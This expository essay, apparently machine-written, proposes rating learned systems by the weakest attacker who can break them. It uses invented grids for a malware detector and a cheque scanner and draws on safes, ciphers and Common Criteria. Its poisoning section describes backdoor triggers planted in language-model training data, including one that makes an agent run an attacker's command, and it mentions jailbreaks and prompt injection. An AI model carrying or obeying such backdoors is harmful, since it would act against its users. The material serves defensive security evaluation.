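# Rating the resilience of learned systems by the weakest attacker who can succeed

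## Rating a learned system by the weakest attacker who can beat it

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from a model trained on data, such as an image classifier, malware detector or chatbot. People who have to buy or regulate such a system will eventually ask who could break it and what that person would need. A resilience level describes the weakest attacker who succeeded in testing, in terms of what the attacker knew, what resources they had and what they could access. To assign a level, testers define what counts as a break and then try attackers of different strengths. More familiar reports give either a simple pass or the share of attacks that worked for one assumed attacker.

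### Learned systems and the ways to attack them

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security research on machine learning, uses a malware classifier as its running example. The classifier's developers collect many programs, each labelled malicious or benign. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to narrow the gap between its predictions and those labels, without anyone writing a rule for what makes a program malicious. The developers check the result on programs they kept out of training, then fix the parameters and use the model on new programs.

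Accuracy measured this way is an average over naturally occurring inputs. As Papernot and colleagues point out, a model could in the extreme case score 100% and still be wrong about inputs that almost never occur by chance, and an attacker can search for those inputs. More random testing helps little. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

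An attacker can alter an input so that the model gets it wrong, for instance by rewriting a malicious program so that it still does its damage but looks benign to the detector. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants or changes examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct the model or recover data that went into it, such as patients' records. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce what its developers meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions into material that the model processes. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoning, extraction, automated jailbreaking and prompt injection among the techniques attackers now use.

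### Describing the attacker

A threat model describes the attacker a system should withstand. Carlini and colleagues build it from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For rating, it helps to split capabilities into resources and access, which gives the threat model four parts.

The attacker's goal comes first because it determines what counts as success. For a malware detector, the only error that usually matters is passing a malicious program as benign, since an attacker gains little from making a harmless program look dangerous. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and its defences, along with the attacker's own expertise. Resources are the time, money, computing power and equipment available to the attacker. Access is what the attacker can interact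 with, and how often.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven forms of access, from control of the whole production pipeline to the ability to place an object in front of a camera. Two of them differ only in whether a query returns the model's probability for each class or only the predicted class. The paper lists knowledge separately, which is useful because a paying customer may send thousands of queries without knowing anything about the inside of the system, while an outsider may know exactly which public model the vendor uses but have no account. An attacker profile is one stated combination of knowledge, resources and access. It excludes the attacker's goal because testers hold the goal fixed while they vary the attacker.

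Much of the literature reduces all this to three labels. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows nothing, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between. The labels are convenient but rather unreliable, because papers define them differently. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) equates black-box with "zero knowledge", yet allows that attacker some idea of what the detector looks at, such as whether it only inspects a program's code without running it. Carlini and colleagues reserve "white-box" for complete knowledge of the model and its parameters, while Papernot and colleagues require only some information about the model or its training data. Someone who knows a neural network's structure but not its parameters is therefore a white-box attacker in one paper and a grey-box attacker in another. The labels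 also don't cover money or time. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes that researchers often treat knowledge and capabilities as simply present or absent. This doesn't distinguish an attacker who can make ten queries from one who can make ten million.

The strongest attacker beats nearly every learned system, so that result doesn't separate a good product from a bad one. It is more useful to know how much weaker an attacker can be and still win. Carlini and colleagues make a serious argument against studying weaker attackers. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They reason that a system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, while the reverse does not hold, and they see no justification for studying an attacker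 who is unaware of the defence. This would settle the matter if systems regularly survived the strongest attacker, but they rarely do. Carlini and colleagues themselves note that most proposed defences are found, soon after publication, to have been evaluated incorrectly or incompletely.

Kerckhoffs' principle still limits what may count as an obstacle. A rating is of little use if it depends on nobody finding out how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A cryptographic key can meet both conditions, but the general design of a filter meets neither.

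### Three reports on one detector

Security tests usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or targets on which an attack reaches its goal. The choice between counting attempts and counting targets matters a good deal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both figures for an automated search that attacked a language model. In biology and chemistry, attempts rarely worked, and fewer than half of the test scenarios could be broken. In the other areas, including cyberattacks and influence operations, individual attempts also rarely worked, but a persistent search could still break most scenarios. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% success rate per attempt, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of a break. Real attempts are seldom independent,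 so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why a low success rate per attempt may offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

An invented example makes the difference between kinds of report easier to see. Suppose a company sells hospitals a malware detector as an online service. The attacker's goal is a malicious program that still works and that the detector labels benign. The testers take 200 malicious programs, and before they start they decide that an attack counts as feasible once it gets 10% of them through. That figure is the success threshold. Their results look like this:

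| What the attacker has | Queries per program | Programs that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 100 | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Verdicts only | 1,000 | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Verdicts only | 5,000 | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| A copy of the model | None | 170 of 200 (85%) |

If the requirement was a rate below 5% with 100 queries, the company could truthfully advertise that its detector passed robustness testing. A hospital reading the advertisement would not learn that the test had a query limit, or that the service it is buying has none.

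A more candid report would say that the rate is 3% for an attacker who sees only verdicts and has 100 queries per program. The hospital could then at least ask whether its own attackers resemble that one, but it still wouldn't know the rate at 200 queries or at 5,000. A rival product could have an identical report, with the same 3% at 100 queries, and yet might fail badly at 200.

Real test results also depend on the assumed attacker. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), language models acted as attackers, writing probes to expose vulnerable behaviour in code. The strongest, GPT-5.4, succeeded on 20.17% of tasks with a single probe and on 40.34% with ten to twenty. Weaker models levelled off sooner. Telling GPT-5.4 which type of weakness to look for did not raise its success rate. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which one language model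 attacks another over several rounds, notes that the attacking model and its search procedure also affect which failures an evaluation finds. *SIR* (2026), on attacks against agents that operate a computer, adds that the success rate does not measure how long a system holds out. Bitton and colleagues similarly object that the standard software libraries for testing robustness measure how well attack algorithms perform against a model but ignore where the model is deployed and what each attack requires of the attacker.

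For the invented detector, the testers would report two attackers in the resilience level, because neither is plainly weaker than the other. One sees only verdicts and can send 5,000 queries per program, while the other has a copy of the model and needs no queries. Knowing this, the hospital can ask for a cap on queries per account and ask how the company guards the model file.

The level leaves out several things a reader should know. The testers tried 1,000 queries and 5,000 but nothing between, so the real crossing point could be 1,500. The level also doesn't show that one of the two attackers gets 24% of programs through and the other 85%, which is a reason to print the table next to it. It doesn't show how many such attackers exist or how much harm they would do. The largest gap is that testers can report only the attacks they thought of. Someone with a better idea might need 50 queries,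 and the reader's main protection against that is an account of how hard the testers looked.

### Safes, ciphers and the name

Safes have long had ratings of this kind. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) sorts safes into classes by the tools the testers may use, the minutes they get and the sides they may attack. *Cyber Underwriters Lab?* (Schneier, 2001) explains that the testers are real safecrackers, and that a TL-15 rating means the safe is secure against a burglar with safecracking tools and 15 minutes of working time. Higher classes add torches, then explosives, and the suffix X6 means that the testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door. Buyers can more or less tell from the label what kind of burglar the safe resisted, whereas a resilience level describes an attacker who got in. The label doesn't show how much longer the safe would have held, so one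 that would have given way after 16 minutes can carry the same TL-15 label as one that would have lasted 29.

The European standard for safes rates them by the effort a burglar would need. In the 2012 text, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces, one unit is the resistance a safe offers to one minute's work with a basic tool. Tools that make a burglar easier to detect, through noise or smoke, count for more per minute, and a tool that is hard to obtain, carry or use adds a fixed amount. A grade I safe has to reach 30 units before the testers gain partial access and 50 before they gain complete access; for grade X the figures are 900 and 1,350. The drafters concede that the results depend on the testers' skill, and that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than tests. A learned system's rating also depends on its testers' skill, but slower real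 attacks would be less reassuring, because an attacker on the internet may have more time than the testers did.

The idea of rating computers like safes is also not new. A 1999 proposal by Tan, hosted by the security archive Packet Storm, used the safe industry's method as a model. Schneier argued against it in Communications of the ACM's *Inside Risks* column. He wrote that safecracking tools hardly change, whereas new attacks on computers appear all the time and would make a rating obsolete within months. He also objected that nobody could say what a 9 out of 10 would mean, and that once someone has discovered a sophisticated attack, repeating it takes almost no effort. Naming an attacker instead of awarding a 9 answers the objection about meaning, but the one about repetition is harder to answer. In the invented example, the first attacker uses 5,000 queries per program, but if that attacker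 publishes a recipe that works on other programs too, the next one may need none. A resilience level therefore needs a date and a statement of whether it describes the effort of discovering an attack or of repeating one.

Cryptographers have a cleaner version of the same idea, called the work factor, which is the amount of work it takes to break a cipher. A cipher with a 56-bit key has 2^56 possible keys, about 7.2 × 10^16. If there is no shortcut, a machine that tries a billion keys a second needs about 834 days to try them all, and a thousand such machines need about 20 hours. Whether the cipher is good enough depends on who can afford a thousand machines. In their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers, Saltzer and Schroeder mentioned the work factor as a principle familiar from physical security that applies only imperfectly to computer systems. It also applies imperfectly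 to learned systems, because there is no list of keys to count and testers have to attack the system to find out how much work an attack takes.

"Threat-resilience level", or "resilience level" for short, is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, and the practice goes by other names. Product certifiers under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, use "attack potential" for a point score of the effort an attack needs. In network security, "work factor" can mean the time a team of hired attackers takes to violate a stated security policy. A "weakest adversary" metric, probably the nearest ancestor of the resilience level, compares networks by the smallest set of initial capabilities that lets an attacker in. Others write of the "cost to break" a system. For learned models, *RMF* (2024) proposes a risk measure that records the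 minimum hardware an attacker needs to develop and carry out an attack, along with the attacker's knowledge, goal and time.

Research on altered inputs often reports the smallest change to an input that makes a model err, averaged over many inputs. This average measures the size of the change, not the knowledge or resources an attacker needs to find it, so it does not rate a system by its weakest successful attacker.

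## Comparing attackers and defining the minimum

The testers of the hypothetical malware detector had to report two attackers because each had something the other lacked. Such ties are common, and they follow from the definition of "weaker."

### Stronger, weaker or neither

Suppose Ana can send a service 1,000 queries and sees the probability it gives each class, while Ben can send 500 and sees only the predicted class. If they are otherwise alike, Ana is at least as strong as Ben, because she can do anything he can. Carl also sees only the predicted class, but he can send 5,000 queries. He is stronger than Ben, but nobody can rank him against Ana without deciding how many extra queries a more detailed answer is worth.

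Mathematicians call this kind of comparison a partial order. Whole numbers have a total order, meaning that of any two different numbers, one is larger. A partial order keeps the rule that if Ana is at least as strong as Ben, and Ben is at least as strong as Dora, then Ana is at least as strong as Dora. But it also allows incomparable pairs, such as Ana and Carl, where neither is at least as strong as the other. For two attacker profiles c and d, c ≤ d means that d has at least as much as c of every kind of knowledge, resource and access. If d has less than c of even one kind, the relation does not hold, however large d's other advantages are. A gang with a million dollars but without the model's weights (its numerical parameters) is therefore not stronger than a penniless student who has them.

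The same definition appears elsewhere in security research. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008), a paper on how radio devices establish which other devices are nearby, counts one adversary as stronger than another if the first can do everything the second can, in every setting and against every protocol. This ordering saves a lot of work because an attack that works for a weak adversary also works for every stronger one, and a proof of safety against the strongest adversary covers all the weaker ones.

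Ranking one attacker above another because it has more resources or access assumes that the extra advantages never hurt. The wireless paper mentions a version of this condition in a footnote, which requires that the adversary be free to stay silent. The condition usually holds, since an attacker with 5,000 queries can stop after 500. It can fail when an advantage comes with a drawback the attacker can't avoid. For example, an employee has more access than an outsider but may also be under surveillance that outsiders don't face. Testers should treat these two attackers as incomparable rather than assume that the employee is a better-equipped outsider.

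### Putting knowledge in order

Query counts are easy to order because they are numbers, but knowledge is harder to order. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) ordered attackers who alter images to fool a classifier by what they know. They represent each source of information as an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary device that takes a question and returns information. One oracle returns the model's parameters. Another takes an image and returns the score the model assigns to each class, and a third returns only the label of the winning class. An oracle can also keep track of things such as how many queries the attacker has left.

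One oracle dominates another if the attacker could work out the weaker oracle's output from the stronger one's. Fenaux and Kerschbaum spell this out case by case:

- An exact answer dominates a list of candidates that contains it, and a short list dominates a longer list that includes everything on it. Knowing that the model is a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers, is better than knowing that it is one of five designs.
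- In other cases there must be an efficient procedure that turns the stronger output into the weaker one for every possible input.
- When an oracle returns several separate pieces of information, it dominates another if each piece of the weaker output follows from some piece of the stronger one.
- If neither of two oracles dominates the other, an attacker may still hold both, and the combination dominates each of them.

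Scores dominate labels, since an attacker who sees the scores can find the label by picking the class with the highest one. Labels don't dominate scores, because two models might give identical labels to every image but different scores on one, and an attacker who sees only labels could never tell them apart. Parameters dominate the combination of scores and exact architecture (the layout of the network), because an attacker who has the parameters can read off the layout and run the model. That combination doesn't dominate parameters, at least for the nonlinear models in common use, since infinitely many sets of parameters could fit any finite collection of scores.

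A Hasse diagram is a drawing of a partial order in which stronger items stand higher and a line joins two items when nothing lies between them. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's relations for information about the model give this one, where "candidate list" means a list of possible architectures:

```
                         model parameters
                                |
                   scores + exact architecture
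                     /                      \
    labels + exact architecture      scores + candidate list
         /              \               /              \
 exact architecture   labels + candidate list        scores
         \              /               \              /
           candidate list                    labels
```

If a path leads upwards from one item to another, the higher item dominates. No such path joins "scores" and "exact architecture", so an attacker who has only the scores is neither stronger nor weaker than one who knows only the exact architecture. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also draw diagrams for what the attacker knows about the data, the training method and the defences, but none for money or working time, so anyone rating a system has to add those.

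The diagram orders attacker profiles but doesn't show how far apart they are. Domination requires the attacker to recover the weaker output exactly, but an approximation is often enough for an attacker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out that an attacker with enough queries can approximate the parameters, which is how model stealing works. Two profiles can therefore be incomparable in the diagram but almost equally dangerous.

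Knowledge of one kind can also make up for a lack of another. Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled published results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. An attack that had a candidate list instead of the parameters, along with the training data and some details of the training method, fooled defended models 42.5% of the time on average. Two attacks that had the parameters averaged 42.1% and 41.7%. These figures suggest that the first attacker, whom most papers would call black-box, is not obviously less dangerous than the other two. They don't show that parameters are useless, because the attacks faced different sets of defended models.

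### What the interface gives away

A company can keep a model's parameters secret and still answer queries in a way that reveals them. In *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) surveyed 25 studies of attacks that exploit the explanations some services return for a model's predictions. They argue for treating the attacker's knowledge of the model and what the interface discloses as two separate dimensions.

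The clearest case of an attacker who fits neither "black-box" nor "white-box" is in an experiment by Milli and colleagues. The attacker was trying to copy a network that reads handwritten digits. The attacker did not know the network's parameters, but the service returned the input gradient, which shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries when the service returned labels instead. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a single gradient query reveals all the weights. "Black-box" understates this attacker's access, and "white-box" wrongly implies that the attacker started with the parameters.

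The information an attacker gets from a query therefore varies, so a level of "1,000 queries" means little unless the testers also state what each query returns. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a service may run its model many times to produce one explanation, so testers also need to state whether they count the attacker's requests or the model's runs. If a company switches explanations off, some attackers keep part of the advantage by computing their own explanations from ordinary predictions.

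Suya and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, similarly sort attackers by how detailed the model's feedback is, whether they can query the model interactively, and the amount and quality of their other data. They strengthened an attack that had served as a weak baseline in an earlier paper by adding surrogate models, which are stand-ins the attacker can study at leisure. The improved attack overturned the earlier paper's claims. That paper had underestimated the attacker because its comparison did not make full use of what such an attacker could do.

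### The best attack open to a profile

To rate a profile fairly, testers have to ask what someone could achieve by making the best use of everything in it. Fix the attacker's goal. For a profile c, let A(c) be the set of attacks that an attacker with that profile could carry out, and let S(c) be the success rate of the best of them:

S(c) = the largest success rate of any attack in A(c)

If c ≤ d, every attack in A(c) is also in A(d), because the stronger attacker can ignore whatever the weaker one lacks. The best attack in A(d) is therefore at least as successful as the best in A(c), so S(c) ≤ S(d). This property is called monotonicity, meaning that the success rate never falls as the attacker gets stronger.

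Given a success threshold t, a profile c is a minimal successful attacker if S(c) is at least t and S(b) is below t for every profile b strictly weaker than c. A minimal successful attacker is not necessarily a minimum, which would be weaker than every other successful attacker. A system with several incomparable minimal attackers has no minimum.

If testers consider a finite number of attacker profiles, a profile succeeds exactly when it is at least as strong as one of the minimal attackers. A reader who knows roughly what their own adversaries have can therefore check them against the short list of minimal attackers without seeing the full results.

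Nobody measures S(c) directly. Testers measure the success rates of particular attacks, which can fall as the attacker gains information, even though S cannot. In the results that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compiled for ResNet-50, an attack using only labels succeeded 99.4% of the time, one using scores 98.0%, and one using the parameters 97.1%. The decline does not show that more information hurt the attacker, because the attacks had different limits on how they could change an image and so did not share a goal.

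Where the goal is the same, testers can correct such a table. If the label-only attack does best, they can credit its success rate to attackers who also see scores, since those attackers could have used it. This fixes the inconsistency but doesn't account for attacks that nobody tried. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found two attacks on one defended model that both used its parameters and extra data from the same source as the training set. One succeeded 21.3% of the time and the other 47.0%. The better attack also used the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise, but they doubt that this explains the gap. With a threshold of 30%, testers who had tried only the worse attack would have recorded a failure for an attacker who could succeed. Apart from sampling error, a measured rate is therefore only a lower bound on S(c).

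### A grid with three minimal attackers

Another invented example shows how the definition works. A bank buys a service that examines photographs of cheques and rejects altered cheques. The service consists of a trained classifier and a separate screening program that runs only on the vendor's servers. The attacker wants to get an altered cheque accepted. The testers use 200 altered cheques for each profile and record the best attack they can find. Attackers in the second row also have a collection of similar cheque photographs, and those in the third row have the classifier's weights as well.

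| What the attacker has | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2% | 9% | 31% | 62% |
| Scores and similar data | 6% | 28% | 57% | 81% |
| Weights | 71% | 88% | 95% | 99% |

The columns count only live queries to the service per cheque, because an attacker with the weights can compute the classifier's scores offline as often as they like. If the classifier were the whole service, extra live queries would add nothing for that attacker, who would be stronger than every other profile in the grid. But the service also includes a screening program, and the attacker still needs live queries to find out what it does.

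The first figure in each row that reaches 50% identifies a minimal attacker at that threshold. An attacker who sees only labels needs 100,000 queries, one with scores and similar data needs 10,000, and one with the weights needs 100. Each has more information but fewer queries than the one before, so none is weaker than another and all three are minimal.

At 30%, the same steps give three attackers: one with labels and 10,000 queries, one with scores, similar data and 10,000 queries, and one with weights and 100 queries. The second is no longer minimal, because an attacker with only labels also succeeds with 10,000 queries. This leaves two minimal attackers.

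In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) study a similar structure from the defender's side, asking for the least that a communication protocol has to rely on, such as a key staying secret. In one of their examples, a device proves its identity by encrypting a challenge under two keys, one after the other. A forger needs both keys, so forgery fails as long as either stays secret. The challenge must also be new, because otherwise an attacker could replay an old answer. The protocol therefore has two minimal sets of assumptions: a new challenge with the first key secret, or a new challenge with the second key secret. Neither set is weaker than the other. Mittal and Thakkar show that in general a defender has to remove at least one requirement of every minimal attack, and that the minimal sets of assumptions are the smallest ways to do this.

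The bank can use its list of three attackers in the same way. If the vendor guards the weights and allows no more than 1,000 queries per cheque, the remaining success rates are 28% or lower. The vendor might prefer to allow 10,000 queries and stop returning scores, but the grid doesn't show whether that is safe. An attacker with labels and 10,000 queries succeeds 31% of the time, which is below the threshold, but an attacker may also have a collection of cheque photographs. The testers combined similar data with scores in one row and never tried it with labels, so their results don't show which of the two advantages raised the success rate. Monotonicity implies only that an attacker with labels, similar data and 10,000 queries succeeds between 31% and 57% of the time. If that rate is above the threshold, this attacker would replace the one with scores and similar data on the list of minimal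 attackers.

### Turning three attackers into one level

Buyers tend to want a single level, but a partial order doesn't always provide one. One way to get one is to rank the dimensions. If the bank ranks the number of queries first, the weakest attacker in the grid has the weights and 100 queries. If it ranks information first, the weakest attacker has labels and 100,000 queries. Both rankings are defensible, but the resulting attackers are at opposite corners of the grid.

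The other way to compare attackers is to price everything they use. Suppose a query costs one cent, the similar photographs cost $500, and bribing someone for the weights costs $20,000. The attacker with labels then spends $1,000, the one with scores and similar data spends $600, and the one with the weights, who also buys the photographs, spends $20,501. The attacker with scores spends the least. If the price of a query falls to a tenth of a cent, the attacker with labels spends the least, at $100, while the one with scores spends $510. The two spend the same when a query costs a little over half a cent, so the cheapest attacker can change without any change to the service.

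Cryptographers have the same problem. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) compares ML-KEM-768, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, with the older cipher AES-192. It measures security in bits, and each extra bit doubles the resources needed for the best known attack. If only computing time counts, ML-KEM-768 has 186 bits and AES-192 has 192. But the attack on ML-KEM-768 also needs an enormous amount of memory, while the attack on AES-192 needs almost none. If a bit of memory counts as much as a bit of time, ML-KEM-768 has about 318 bits and AES-192 still has 192. ML-KEM-768 ranks higher once a bit of memory counts for more than about 4.5% of a bit of time.

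Gupta and Rana prove that when a ranking can flip like this, no single rating can reflect the real costs, rank every pair, and stay the same however resources are priced. Point systems for rating attacks also depend on prices, which are fixed before testing starts. This makes their results consistent, but a reader who would have chosen other prices could reach a different ranking. The safest report lists the minimal attackers first, then gives the single level and the prices that produced it.

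### Choosing the threshold

The threshold matters as much as the prices. For the cheque service, these are the minimal attackers at six different thresholds:

| Threshold | Minimal successful attackers |
|---|---|
| 5% | Labels with 1,000 queries; scores and similar data with 100 |
| 10% | Labels with 10,000; scores and similar data with 1,000; weights with 100 |
| 30% | Labels with 10,000; weights with 100 |
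| 50% | Labels with 100,000; scores and similar data with 10,000; weights with 100 |
| 75% | Scores and similar data with 100,000; weights with 1,000 |
| 90% | Weights with 10,000 |

Testers have to fix the success threshold before they see the results. A vendor who could choose it afterwards would pick 90% and report that an attacker needs the weights and 10,000 queries. The threshold should depend on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker and how much a successful one harms everyone else. A criminal could profit from a 5% success rate if the bank just returns rejected cheques, but a threshold of 50% may be more reasonable if one rejection brings the police.

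When a success rate is close to the threshold, a small error can change the list. The 31% for labels with 10,000 queries comes from 62 cheques out of 200, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 25% to 37%. The 28% for scores and similar data with 1,000 queries is just as uncertain. If its true rate were 30%, that attacker would join the list at the 30% threshold. Testers can use more cheques, or at least show which entries would change if the rates moved by a few points.

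A system also makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list a defended model that misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images and 21.6% of images under attack. Under a 20% threshold, that attack would count as feasible, even though it added only 8.7 percentage points to the error rate. Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose subtracting the square of the ordinary error rate from the square of the error rate under attack, which gives 0.03 here on a scale that runs up to 1. The squaring makes the score hard to interpret. Printing the ordinary error rate next to the threshold is probably simpler, and it would let readers see how much of the failure the attacker caused.

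How testers count successes also matters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which AI system is safer, or which attack is better, rest on success rates that measure different things or measure them badly. The same objection applies to the cells of a grid. If testers allow one attacker a single attempt per cheque and count the best of ten attempts for another, the difference between the two rates may come from the counting.

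### Least effort and most damage

In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) had to decide what to hold fixed and what to measure. They studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their agents balance a pole on a moving cart and earn a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. The attacker disturbs what the agent observes at chosen moments so that the agent takes the worst available action.

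Behzadan and Hsu define two measures. "Resilience" is the fewest disturbances that cause the greatest possible loss of points. "Robustness" is the greatest loss that an attacker can cause within a fixed number of disturbances. They tested agents trained with three common learning methods, called DQN, PPO2 and A2C:

| Agent | Disturbances used to cause near-total loss | Points lost with at most 5 disturbances |
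|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 224 |

Both measures rank the agents in the same order, but the gaps look very different. The numbers of disturbances needed to cause near-total loss differ by less than two. When the attacker is allowed five disturbances, the DQN agent loses more than twice as many points as the A2C agent. Let D(k) be the greatest loss an attacker can cause with k disturbances. Ordinary test reports measure robustness, which is D(k) for a fixed k. A resilience level is based on resilience, which is the smallest k that causes a fixed loss.

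The weak point is the phrase "greatest possible loss". If the testers had set the threshold at 450 points, five disturbances would have been enough against the DQN agent, which lost 462.5 points to them. The measure gives a count of about seven instead, because the attacker uses roughly two more disturbances to remove the last 30 points or so. Testers also have to find the greatest loss. Under attack, the DQN agent lost 491.15 points on average and the A2C agent lost 488.16, so the two counts don't describe exactly the same damage. Choosing a threshold in points in advance avoids both problems.

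Behzadan and Hsu found their attacks by training a second agent to carry them out, and they warn that this may not find the best one. They call their result a loose lower bound on resilience because they assumed an attacker who knows everything about the target agent and whose disturbances always work. A real attacker would probably need more disturbances. But the search may also overestimate the minimum, since an attack that uses seven disturbances shows only that seven are enough, and a better one might need four. Most of the disturbances also came early in each run. An attacker who could interfere only later might need more or might not succeed at all, so a full profile would state when the attacker has access as well as how often.

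### Choosing the unit

A level also needs a unit, and the natural choice can be wrong, as it was for data poisoning. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to describe the attacker by the percentage of the training data they controlled. Larger models look safer by that measure, because they train on more text and the same percentage means more poisoned documents.

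Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50.

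The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and at none with 100. The minimum is therefore above 100 and at most 250, both for the smallest model and for one trained on more than 20 times as much text. The successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200, so any threshold between 50 and 200 would have given the same level.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. If testers correctly reported a level of 0.0035% for the small model, anyone applying that figure to the large model would conclude that an attacker needs about 5,400 documents to poison it, more than 20 times the 250 that are enough.

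The pattern also held for other goals. Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% of the data, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. To make a model comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, they then poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

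These experiments left out some of what a real attacker would face. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages, or try more complicated goals. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both. They tried to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer when it encountered a trigger. They poisoned 100 million tokens, or 0.1%, of a 100-billion-token corpus, then put the models through ordinary later training on clean data. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for a model with 600 million parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for one with 4 billion.

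At a 50% threshold, this attacker beats the two larger models and fails against the smallest. The larger models were easier to poison, the opposite of what the old percentages implied. The result for the middle-sized model depends on the counting rule, since the attack's success rate exceeds the threshold by less than two points even with 32 attempts per prompt. Against the largest model, the attack still worked occasionally when the poison made up 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but an attack that works occasionally may be far below the threshold. Hu and colleagues trained every model on a corpus of the same size, so their experiment can't show whether a percentage or a count is the better unit for this goal.

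For some goals, the percentage of poisoned data may be the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, with no trigger. They found that the loss of quality, Δ, relative to a clean model of the same size roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where ε is the share of the training data that is poisoned. The fitted constants C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Because the damage grows gradually, there is no number of documents at which the attack suddenly starts to work, and the minimum depends entirely on how much damage the testers count as a success.

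Testers can check a unit before relying on it by changing something the attacker doesn't control, such as the amount of clean data, and seeing which measure of the attacker's effort stays the same. For the gibberish attack, the number of documents stays roughly constant while the percentage changes. But even the number of documents may be the wrong measure. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 2025 study, notes that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer. In its view, attackers have mainly struggled to get their material into the training data at all, and a count of documents doesn't measure that difficulty.

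## Adding up attacker effort in points

Counts of documents, queries or disturbances each measure one kind of effort, but many attacks need several kinds. Someone attacking the chip in a bank card may need three weeks, an experienced engineer, a confidential data sheet, forty cards to ruin and a laser. Product certifiers assign points to each of these and call the sum the attack potential. A product passes if every attack the evaluators can find has a high enough total.

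### Five levels of scrutiny

The Common Criteria define five levels of vulnerability analysis, coded AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator searches public sources for potential weaknesses in the product and tests whether an attacker could use them. At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluator also studies the developer's design documents for unpublished weaknesses. At AVA_VAN.3, the evaluator also examines the implementation, such as source code, and at the two highest levels the analysis must be increasingly systematic. The product must resist an attacker with Basic attack potential at levels 1 and 2, Enhanced-Basic at level 3, Moderate at level 4 and High at level 5.

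A product can pass with known weaknesses if only an attacker stronger than the one it must resist could exploit them where the product will operate. The evaluator records these as residual vulnerabilities. A weakness that takes Moderate attack potential to exploit is therefore residual at AVA_VAN.3 but causes the product to fail at AVA_VAN.4.

The certificate, like a safe's label, describes an attacker the product withstood. But to award it, evaluators have to work out how much effort the easiest successful attack takes, and a resilience level measures that effort.

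### Devising an attack and repeating it

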